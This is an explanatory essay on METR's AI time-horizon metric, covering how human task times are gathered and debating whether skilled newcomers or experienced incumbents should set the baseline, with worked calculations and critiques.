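# Whose Time Should Measure a Task? Newcomers and Experienced Workers as the Human Baseline for AI Time Horizons

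## How human time became a measure of AI capability

An AI system's time horizon measures its capability in human working time. Evaluators time people on a set of tasks and test AI systems on the same tasks. A system's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people about two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the most widely shared charts of AI progress.

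An AI system's time horizon depends on which people were timed. Most of the people METR timed were skilled contractors who were new to each task. Employees who do similar work for a living already know their files, tools and colleagues, and can often finish sooner. If METR had timed them instead, the same AI systems would have had shorter horizons. Anyone who uses horizons to forecast AI progress, or to judge which parts of a job AI can do, has to decide which group should be the baseline.

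### Why measure in time

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which they count a system's successes. Once systems have gone from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly every one, researchers move on to a harder set whose scores share no unit with the old one's. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, described the aim as finding a single vertical axis on which to plot many years of progress. The time a task takes a human can serve as that axis, because it applies to both a two-second question and a day-long project.

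The idea of measuring AI against human time is older than METR's chart. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They credit the researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed grading AI by how long a person would be given to do the same work. Ngo's "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people given a month of working hours for a task.

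A task's length doesn't fully capture its difficulty, since a hard task can be short. Daniel Filan raised this when he interviewed Rein for AXRP, comparing two math problems. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving an easy differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how. If METR times only people who can do a task, its measurement misses part of the difficulty.

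Rein replied that METR wants expertise to drop out of the measure. AI systems could already solve olympiad problems that defeat almost everyone, but they still failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on rare expertise would not have captured whatever they lacked. Rein suggested that with expertise factored out, what remains may be closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he thought that number would be hard to determine in practice. So the method assumes that the person being timed knows the field. Rein's argument does not settle how well that person should know the particular project.

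### From timed tasks to a horizon

One task in METR's collection, called munge_data, shows how the procedure works. The person receives example files in JSON, a common text format for structured data, from before and after a conversion. They have to infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a short Python program that applies them to new data. Kwa and colleagues list the human time for this task as 56 minutes.

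An AI agent gets the task too. (An agent here is a model together with software that lets it run commands and read the results.) In the original study each agent made about eight attempts at each task, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to each agent's record across all the tasks:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at the task.
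- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is the steepness of the curve, that is, how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The human timings supply t, and the fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

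To work a prediction by hand, take o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its horizon was about 110 minutes. A value for β follows from another of the paper's results: the horizon at an 80% success rate is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. A probability of 80% means odds of four to one, so if the ratio is five, β must equal ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. For munge_data, then:

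ln 110 − ln 56 = 0.675

0.675 × 0.86 = 0.58

σ(0.58) = 0.64

The curve gives o3 a 64% chance of success on this task, compared with about 90% on a nine-minute task and 22% on an eight-hour one.

Only the ratio of h to t enters the formula, so the prediction stays the same if both are scaled equally. Suppose METR had timed people who finish every task in a quarter of the time. Munge_data would then count as a 14-minute task and o3's horizon would fall to about 27 minutes without any change in o3, but the predicted chance of success would still be 64%. The prediction is wrong if t and h are based on different workers. Combining the faster workers' 14 minutes with the 110-minute horizon based on the slower workers' times gives 85%, which is far too high.

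The curve is also an approximation. Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The refitted line is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them a few minutes. Outside that range, a straight line fits fairly well. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold.

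A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

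### Whose times METR uses

The original collection had three main parts, and METR obtained the human times differently for each.

| Suite | Tasks | Human duration | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Timed attempts by METR staff |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Timed attempts by contractors; researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
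| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Fixed by design |

METR calls the people it times "baseliners". They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Rein said METR wanted people who would naturally be expected to do such tasks, so that a one-hour horizon would translate directly into the real world. People picked at random off the street never do these tasks in real life, Rein explained, so their times would reveal little about the work.

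The baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The tasks are self-contained, so neither people nor agents need to know anything about a surrounding project. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones.

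METR calculates t as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If three people need 20, 40 and 160 minutes, the geometric mean is about 50 minutes, while the ordinary average is about 73. Rein's reason for this choice is that completion times vary by multiples, so one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average. METR leaves failed attempts out of t. Rein acknowledged that a failure by a competent person is some evidence that a task is hard, but thought METR would need many more attempts per task to make good use of it. Noise and bias of this kind affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times that it tested.

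Unlike HCAST, RE-Bench fixes the time for each task and measures the score people reach. Its tasks are open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as repairing a neural network that has been partly scrambled. They have no set endpoint, and scores improve with effort. METR rates every task at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Better-informed participants would therefore raise the pass mark without changing the eight-hour rating, whereas on HCAST they would shorten the measured time.

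### Skill, context and practice

At least three things can make one person faster than another at the same task, and arguments about baselines go wrong when people confuse these causes.

Skill is general ability in a field, which a worker carries from one employer to the next. In Rein's example, writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a more junior person perhaps 15 to 30. METR's hiring criteria concern skill.

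Context is information that experienced employees use on a task but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts don't know. METR's examples are previous conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with an existing code base. When a large piece of software has a bug, the maintainer, the developer responsible for that code, may recognise the error message, remember which recent change touched that part of the program, and correct one line. A contractor who programs just as well must first learn how to run the software and which of several hundred files matter. When METR compared the two on issues in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

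Practice here means having done the identical task before. Someone who has solved munge_data once knows the conversion rules and could write the program again in a fraction of the 56 minutes. They may have gained no skill and no context useful for other tasks. Practice matters less for a bug, which a maintainer normally fixes once, than for a report that an accountant prepares in the same form every month.

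METR's baseliners are skilled but have little context for the tasks or practice at them. A worker in that position, such as a freelancer or a new hire, is a low-context worker. An incumbent, someone who holds the job now, also has the context and, for recurring duties, the practice. The slowdown factor is the low-context worker's time on a task divided by the incumbent's, and it is 5 to 18 in METR's comparison. METR's published figures are based on low-context workers. On its results page, METR describes a two-hour task as what someone "with low or no prior context" could complete in two hours, and acknowledges that its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would need in the course of ordinary work.

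### Where horizons stand in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3 had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months over that period (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Progress already seemed faster towards the end of the period, and it has since far outpaced the old trend.

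Recent models have also become too capable for METR's tasks to measure their time horizons precisely. In February 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the collection held only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures to fit a curve to, small decisions in the analysis started to affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

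On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with a much longer range of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the two headline figures: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures agree fairly well with the earlier measurement. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would reach 40 hours, or one work week, in a little over six months. A work week is about twenty times o3's horizon.

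The new tasks make it harder to ignore whose time serves as the baseline. According to Cotra, METR's longest tasks were already more likely than its short ones to have a guessed human time, because paying several professionals to spend days on one exercise is expensive. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) likewise describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than those in the first collection. Anyone making such an estimate has to imagine a particular worker, and a task that takes a newcomer a week may take an experienced worker only a day or two. The update also included work that calls for judgment, on which AI did much worse. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

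People compare these durations with the tasks of an occupation because occupations can be described as lists of tasks, and O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, provides such lists for the American economy. If each task had a human duration, one could compare it with the current horizon to estimate which parts of a job AI can do now and when the rest might follow. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate any job made up of eight-hour tasks. The first reason it gives is that the horizon refers to the work of a newcomer, who lacks context and so gets less done in eight hours than a professional. It adds that horizons differ greatly between fields, and that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

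## The case for timing people who are new to the task

METR deliberately chose skilled newcomers as its human baseline. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explained the choice in a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating* (2026). According to an edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, she wanted a measure with which people could understand what a given horizon implies for the world, and on which horizons would grow predictably. Newcomers' times plausibly meet both criteria.

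### Equal information

An AI agent begins a METR task with the instructions, some files and whatever it learned in training. Barnes said that training gives models roughly what a person could find on the public internet or learn at university. It doesn't teach them a company's proprietary software or the history of a particular problem. A skilled contractor who has just received the task is in much the same position.

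If a maintainer fixes a bug in five minutes, that time excludes the months of earlier work that made such a quick fix possible. Tim Scarfe, who conducted the interview, described experienced workers as almost in "automation mode" because they already have an outline of the solution in mind. Comparing an agent with them would count the time it takes to understand the project as part of the agent's task but not the human's.

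### Tasks that other people can repeat

Each HCAST task consists of instructions, starter files and a program that scores the result. Because everything specific to the task is in the package or on the internet, METR can give it to several contractors, and another laboratory could do the same. Repetition matters because, according to Barnes, times often differ by a factor of three even among people with the right expertise. By contrast, a company may have only one or two maintainers who know its code well enough to serve as the baseline for fixing a bug in it. Once one of them has fixed the bug, timing that person again would measure the effect of practice.

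Automatic scoring also depends on self-contained tasks. A program can compare an output file with the right answer, but it can't easily judge whether a repair suits an organisation's priorities. When METR compared contractors with maintainers on its own code, the maintainers had to grade the solutions by hand. Hand grading would be slow for a full evaluation, in which METR runs each new model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs.

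These tasks are tidier than most work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that they are mostly closed-ended and need no further context, whereas real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate. In the AXRP interview, Rein mentioned a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them and the instructions say what to do. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limitations that AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate models' real-world performance.

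Many of METR's tasks have no experienced workers to time. METR's staff write tasks from scratch and make some of them strange on purpose, so that nobody can solve them by following a published tutorial. One task is to build a language model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation, which nobody does for a living. Only the author is familiar with such a task, and the author would be fast because they already know a solution. A skilled newcomer is therefore the best-qualified person available. The argument doesn't extend to tasks taken from real projects, which do have maintainers, and Rein said METR was considering more tasks of that kind.

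### Finding things out is part of the work

A contractor's recorded time includes reading the instructions, exploring the files and looking things up. To see how long this took, Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all 50 attempts, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

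The case for counting the time newcomers spend finding things out is that the agent has to do this too, and on long tasks it may be most of the work. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems. The worker has to build up context along the way, because understanding those problems requires remembering what they have already tried. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested were often bad at seeking out information. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file documenting a software interface, but the agents typically guessed the commands and read the file only after getting an error. If METR had stopped the clock while people read documentation, it would have rated this task as short, even though the agents' mistake was not reading the documentation first.

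However, METR doesn't count orientation time in its shortest tasks, the SWAA tasks. These are meant to be single steps with no context to learn, so the clock starts only after the person has read the general instructions. The time for a three-second task therefore covers only reading a question and choosing an answer, while the time for a one-hour task includes an unknown amount of orientation.

### What a two-hour task means

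METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work by a new hire or freelance contractor. In Barnes's version, an employer might ask whether they could contract the work out to a model, or use the model in place of a new employee during that employee's first week. This reading gives the horizon a practical meaning without implying anything about the rest of the job.

It also explains why METR warns against applying horizons to a professional's own working day. In the interview with Barnes, Rein gave a sense of how misleading that could be. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but he thought it almost certainly wrong to conclude that the model could do anything that takes you 12 hours in your own job. A contractor might need weeks for such a task. If "weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, the slowdown factor is about 6.7 and the task counts as 80 hours on METR's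 scale. With the same steepness as in the o3 example (β = 0.86), the predicted chance of success is:

σ(0.86 × (ln 12 − ln 80)) = 0.16

Someone who applied the 12-hour horizon directly to their own working hours would expect 50%.

The people METR times are more like freelancers working from a fixed brief than new hires. A real new hire can ask colleagues questions, and a manager will notice if the work is going in the wrong direction. The LessWrong essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* compares the baseliners to disoriented employees on their first day. One commenter objected even to the example of a smart intern, because the benchmark tests neither talking to colleagues nor searching for new context. Kwa acknowledged that very long horizons are ambiguous. Because none of METR's tasks involves an extended exchange with a person, it would be unclear whether an AI system with a three-year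 horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

### Do equal instructions mean equal knowledge?

The parity argument assumes that a model and a contractor with the same instructions know about the same amount. METR's comparison on its own code gives reason to doubt this. Some contractors didn't know what DVC was (a tool for tracking data and rerunning analyses) or had to remind themselves how bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling data) works. The models consistently knew the tools and techniques but struggled to work within a large existing code base. METR tries to match contractors to suitable tasks, but Rein said it sometimes picks someone who has never used a crucial tool.

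The time contractors spend looking up facts that models already know lengthens the task's rating without making the task harder for the agent, and so lengthens the agent's horizon. If contractors spent a quarter of their time on every task this way, people who already knew the facts would finish in three-quarters of the time, and a 12-hour horizon would become nine hours. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. A bigger worry is that the share varies between tasks. A task built around one obscure tool could take contractors several times as long as people who use it every day, and would look much harder than other tasks that are equally difficult for a model.

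People also know things that agents don't. Rein's example was a manager who mentions looking forward to seeing the results tonight. An employee understands that a first draft is due in a few hours, while an agent knows only what is in its prompt. METR found that agents often submitted their work far too early when they had no sense of the effort expected, so it now puts them on a similar footing to people by telling them how much of their budget they have used.

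In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale questions whether parity is desirable at all. The post argues that most software development requires a lot of context, and that humans probably owe part of their advantage over models to having it. METR removes that advantage by designing tasks that need little context and giving them to people who have little. The post recommends using tasks that need as much context as an average software job, and timing people who have that context.

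This objection holds if the question is when AI will do an incumbent's job as well as the incumbent. Parity is more relevant to someone choosing between a model and an outside contractor for a piece of work. Even then, its relevance depends on how people use the model, because an agent with access to a company's documents and old correspondence may start with more context than a contractor would.

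### A yardstick need not resemble the agent

Another defence of newcomers' times doesn't need parity, because it treats human time purely as a scale of difficulty. METR's method is a variation on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability, usually both at once from the same results. METR instead sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time and estimates only the agent's ability. The people who supply the times don't need to know what the agent knows, as long as tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that they are, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks.

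A human baseline needs to be consistent. Kwa wrote that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that applying one convention consistently mattered most. He considered the growth rate and the projected date of a one-month horizon more important than any single model's figure. Filan made a similar point in a discussion with Rein about the history of the thermometer. Early scientists needed a reference temperature that different people could reproduce, and proposals such as the hottest day of summer didn't work. Evaluators can hire contractors with similar backgrounds year after year, whereas experienced workers' context differs from one employer to the next.

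METR's scale is not fully consistent either, because it mixes staff members' times with contractors' and relies on estimates for many of the longest tasks. Kwa passed on a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

Human difficulty can also be a poor guide to machine difficulty. Rein's example was multiplying ten-digit numbers just before electronic calculators arrived. Machines soon mastered this task, although the cost of paying people to do it would have suggested a very long wait.

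The yardstick defence works better for trends than for individual horizons. If the scale only has to be consistent, "12 hours" is a position on it and has no direct meaning for an employer. Barnes also wanted people to be able to interpret the number, which requires knowing whose 12 hours it means.

### Reporting who was timed

Evaluators can at least describe the people they timed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, sets out what a developer should disclose about a human baseline:

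- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- the conditions of the human test, including the resources participants could use
- the human results, and any differences between the human test and the AI test
- a brief justification if the human results use a different summary measure from the AI results and are not a simple average

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

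METR has published much of the equivalent information, including its contractors' backgrounds and its reasons for using the geometric mean. It also discloses that people working on RE-Bench could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Barnes said that METR recruited people through public advertisements, job boards and its staff's professional networks.

Her account also shows why recruitment belongs on the list, since qualifications alone would have misled readers about who did better. On RE-Bench, people with more years of experience tended to do worse, and those who came through METR's own network did better than outside candidates with stronger qualifications.

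Baseliners' qualifications and recruitment mainly show how skilled they are. Kwa and colleagues say that a horizon is also always relative to the baseliners' context, but a developer could list every participant's degrees and years of experience without mentioning whether they had seen the code before.

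## The case for timing experienced workers

When an employer considers giving a task to an AI system, someone on the staff usually does that task already, so the relevant comparison is how long that person takes. How long a newcomer would need matters only if the employer would otherwise hire one.

### The time an employer has to beat

Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which can sometimes complete a task that takes one of METR's contractors five hours. If an engineer with more relevant expertise would need only one hour, the five-hour figure is a misleading guide to whether the model can replace that engineer.

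An example with invented prices shows how this could change an employer's decision. Suppose engineers and contractors both cost $80 an hour. An AI agent costs $20 to run and succeeds half the time. Someone spends half an hour ($40) checking its work, and when it fails, a person does the task.

| Who does the task now | Cost without AI | Expected cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor, in 5 hours | $400 | $20 + $40 + half of $400 = $260 |
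| The company's own engineer, in 1 hour | $80 | $20 + $40 + half of $80 = $100 |

The same agent doing the same task saves $140 at a company that relies on contractors and loses $20 at one with an experienced engineer. Much of the difference comes from checking the agent's work, which takes half an hour. That is a tenth of the time a contractor would need to do the task, and half the time the engineer would need.

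Outsiders can't do some tasks at all. To explain why AI hadn't taken over email, a writer at Epoch AI went through messages from the past year. One followed up on a conversation about a project, so replying required knowing what the two people had discussed. Another was about a possible job, so replying required knowing whether the recipient was interested and when they were free. An AI system wouldn't have this information. The recipient might reply in minutes, but a contractor who had only the email could not reply properly however long they took. METR's invented puzzles are the opposite case, because there are no experienced workers to time.

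### Standard time in industrial engineering

Industrial engineers settled on the qualified worker as the baseline for human task times long before anyone evaluated AI agents. The International Labour Organization's textbook *Introduction to Work Study* (1992) defines work measurement as establishing how long a qualified worker needs for a task at a set pace. A qualified worker has acquired the skill, knowledge and other attributes to do the work to satisfactory standards of quantity, quality and safety. Online Clothing Study's *Work Study and Industrial Engineering Terms and Definitions* reproduces both definitions. Managers use the times to balance workloads and set bonus pay, so times based on trainees would lead them to hire too many people.

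The calculation has three steps:

1. An observer times the worker and rates their pace. A rating of 100 means standard performance, the pace that qualified workers naturally keep up over a whole shift without over-exertion.
2. Multiplying the observed time by the rating and dividing by 100 gives the basic time.
3. Adding allowances, mainly for rest and personal needs, gives the standard time.

Suppose a fast clerk enters an invoice in 5 minutes at a rating of 120. The basic time is 5 × 120 / 100 = 6 minutes. A slower colleague who takes 7.5 minutes at a rating of 80 has the same basic time, because 7.5 × 80 / 100 is also 6. With an allowance of 12%, the standard time is 6.72 minutes.

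Now suppose a new clerk takes 20 minutes, most of it spent finding out which budget the invoice belongs to. The clerk works at an ordinary pace, so the observer gives a rating of 100 and the basic time is 20 minutes. Only a rating of 30, which describes someone working very slowly, would bring it down to 6. Rating corrects for pace but not for missing knowledge, and the textbook's definition of standard performance applies only to workers who already know the specified method.

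IISE's *Z94.17*, a glossary from a professional body for industrial engineers, defines a qualified operator as someone whose training, skill and experience let them do a task within acceptable limits of quality and time. METR's contractors might not meet this definition. A contractor who eventually fixes a bug has met the quality limit, but if they take at least five times as long as the maintainer, they would probably miss any time limit that the maintainer's employer set.

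METR also asks people to work as fast as they can and adds no time for rest, which shortens its times relative to standard times. But a 12% allowance has far less effect than a slowdown factor of 5.

The industrial method suits work that people repeat in a known way, so that an observer can time several cycles. It fits software less well because a maintainer fixes most bugs only once, and so has the context of a qualified factory worker but not the practice. Evaluators could still time people who know the work, even if they couldn't calculate a standard time for each bug.

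### How O*NET collects its data

Most attempts to identify which parts of a job AI can do start from O*NET, whose descriptions come largely from people who hold the jobs. The U.S. Department of Labor collects the data "directly from incumbent workers" at randomly sampled workplaces.

O*NET first selects workplaces from a list of roughly 18 million in the United States, choosing from industries where the occupation is common. A contact at each workplace then lists everyone there who does the job, and the survey contractor draws names at random, with a limit of eight people per occupation at each workplace. Each person fills in one of three questionnaires, on work activities, working conditions or knowledge. All three contain the same questions about tasks. An occupation is complete once each questionnaire has at least 15 usable responses, so at least 45 people have answered the task questions.

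For occupations that are rare or hard to reach, O*NET recruits experts instead. They must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have been involved in it within the past six months. O*NET has relied more on experts as response rates have fallen, and it now also lists job postings, analysts' ratings and machine learning among its sources.

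O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so anyone who compares it with a time horizon has to supply the durations. Incumbents' times are the natural choice because the task lists describe what incumbents do. But O*NET is designed to distinguish occupations from one another, not to capture every difference between jobs in different industries. Its descriptions therefore leave out most of the context that makes incumbents fast, which weakens the argument for using their times. A contractor could attempt many of the tasks as worded in O*NET, but in an actual workplace those tasks involve a particular employer's files and customers.

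The database also includes a measure of how long people take to become competent. O*NET OnLine's *Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP)* defines this as the time a typical worker takes to gain the techniques, knowledge and fluency needed for average performance in a specific job. Its nine levels range from a short demonstration to more than ten years. The measure comes from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an older government reference work, and it guided O*NET's Job Zones, which group occupations by preparation.

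Preparation, as O*NET measures it, can include school, an apprenticeship, training on the job and experience in related jobs. It excludes the orientation that a fully qualified worker needs to get used to the special conditions of a new job. METR's contractors are fully qualified but need this kind of orientation on every task, and their recorded times include it.

### Critics who say contractor times flatter AI

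Several critics, Witkin in the most detail, argue that contractors' times make AI look more capable than it is. METR acknowledges in its paper on the HCAST tasks that the people it timed "had little to no outside context or prior experience on the tasks", and that some tasks only loosely matched their expertise. Witkin cites both points, along with the time these people spent looking things up and the 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors' and maintainers' times, and concludes that the human times are almost certainly inflated, which would inflate the AI time horizons too.

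Whether the times are "inflated" depends on whom they are supposed to represent. A five-hour time is too long for an experienced worker who needs one hour, but it may be accurate for a newcomer, which is how METR says to read it on its results page. Witkin's complaint about labelling is harder to answer. In its announcements, METR described the times as how long tasks take "humans", and most readers would not take that to mean skilled people who had never seen the task.

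Witkin also objects to hourly pay. METR paid contractors $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. Witkin reasons that most people therefore earned more by working slowly. Epoch AI thought this scheme encouraged quick guesses and giving up early, because contractors could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The effect of pay on the times is therefore less clear than the effect of missing context.

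Another incentive affected METR's time estimates for tasks that nobody completed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such task. METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor reported honestly and trusted the tester, but was uneasy about the incentive. The contributor also expected the times from successful attempts to be slightly too low, especially on hard tasks, so this account doesn't support the claim that METR's times are generally too long.

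The objection from tuesdaybornwhale, that METR's tasks need far less context than ordinary programming, applies even if the times are accurate. A contractor's time could be a fair baseline for the test and still reveal little about programming work that needs more context.

A common reply to all these critics is that only the trend matters, and the doubling time would stay the same if every human time were off by the same factor. Witkin doubts that the factor is the same for all tasks. Specialists can't do very short tasks much faster, but they might finish long tasks in much less time. If so, using specialists' times would reduce the measured length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and AI progress would look slower.

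### The months an incumbent's time leaves out

The main objection to timing incumbents is that their speed has a cost that the stopwatch misses. Before anyone could fix a bug in an hour, they spent months learning the code. The employer paid for those months, and arguably each task should bear a share of the cost:

full time per task = t + C / N

- t is the incumbent's time for the task.
- C is the total cost of onboarding in hours, including both the new employee's lost output and the time colleagues spend helping.
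- N is the number of tasks the employee completes before leaving.

O*NET's training estimates give a rough idea of how long onboarding takes. For the Job Zone that includes bank tellers and customer service representatives, the estimate is a few months to a year of working with experienced employees. That includes learning the occupation as well as how the particular employer works, so it probably overstates the time needed to learn the employer's context alone.

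Suppose a new employee works 1,800 hours a year on tasks that take an incumbent one hour. For the first three months, or 450 hours, they work at half speed and so lose 225 hours of output. Colleagues spend another 75 hours helping, which makes C 300 hours. The result depends on how long the employee stays:

| Time in the job | Tasks completed | Full time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 225 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
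| 6 months | 675 | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 1 year | 1,575 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 3 years | 5,175 | 1 hour 3 minutes |

For someone who stays three years, onboarding adds about 6% to the time for each task. Even if onboarding lasted a full year and added four times as much time, a one-hour task would take only 1 hour 16 minutes. A contractor with a slowdown factor of 5 would need five hours for every such task. In steady jobs, then, the months of onboarding don't justify replacing an incumbent's time with a newcomer's.

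Onboarding matters more when people use what they learn only a few times. If newcomers take five times as long as incumbents, context saves four hours on each task that takes an incumbent one hour, so an employee must complete 300 / 4 = 75 such tasks to recover the 300 hours spent on onboarding. With longer tasks, the employee needs proportionally fewer, but the break-even point is still 75 hours of work at an incumbent's speed. If newcomers took only one and a half times as long, it would be 600 hours. A company that needs two small repairs a year to an old payroll program would do better to pay a contractor for five hours each time than to train someone.

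Whether onboarding counts also depends on the decision the employer faces. If the experienced worker is still in the job, the employer has already paid for onboarding and can't recover that money by switching to AI, so the comparison should include only the cost of the worker's time. If the worker has just resigned, the employer would have to train a successor, so the comparison should also include the cost of onboarding. It should include the cost of setting up the AI system too, such as connecting it to the company's files and writing down rules that employees know by heart.

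### Choosing which incumbents to time

Experienced workers differ in speed, and a company may have only one person who knows a given system. Factory observers reduce this problem by adjusting recorded times for each worker's pace, but the adjustment relies on the observer's own idea of a normal pace. It is also hard to apply to programmers, because an observer can't see how fast someone thinks, as they can with a clerk handling invoices. METR's contractors also vary, however, often by a factor of three. An evaluator could also collect tasks from many employers and record how long each one takes the person who normally does it. Individual times would be noisy, but some of the noise would average out across the collection.

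Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research should use unusually fast experienced workers as the comparison. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be quicker than the people it timed. The *AI 2027* forecast, for instance, concerns a "superhuman coder", which Epoch AI describes as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Yet one of the forecast's methods extrapolates METR's horizons, which are based on the times of people new to the task.

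In other cases newcomers now do the work, as when a company sends overflow work to an agency, hires temporary staff every summer or loses most of its recruits within months. The newcomer's time is then the better baseline for the employer, because the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the task. Many workplaces have both kinds of worker. If incumbents take time t, and newcomers do a share s of the tasks and take k times as long, the average time is t(1 − s + sk). With k = 5, a task that takes incumbents one hour takes an average of 1 hour 24 minutes when newcomers do a tenth of the work, and three hours when they do half.

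## How contractor times can misstate difficulty

Tasks that take contractors longer are usually harder for AI too. But some things that slow contractors down don't affect AI, and METR's method of collecting times introduces further errors.

### Scrambled file names

In an experiment by METR, scrambling file names raised the time people needed for a task from 24 minutes to 53. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 succeeded in 34% of attempts with the original names and 50% with the scrambled ones.

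METR's formula predicts the opposite. Kwa and colleagues put o1's horizon at about 39 minutes. With the same steepness as in the o3 example, its predicted chances of success are:

Original names: σ(0.86 × (ln 39 − ln 24)) = 0.60

Scrambled names: σ(0.86 × (ln 39 − ln 53)) = 0.43

The prediction falls by 17 percentage points, but the actual rate rose by 16. The rise could be due to chance, since with 50 attempts on each version, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the names made no difference to o1. But a 16-point rise would be much less likely if the true rate had fallen by 17 points.

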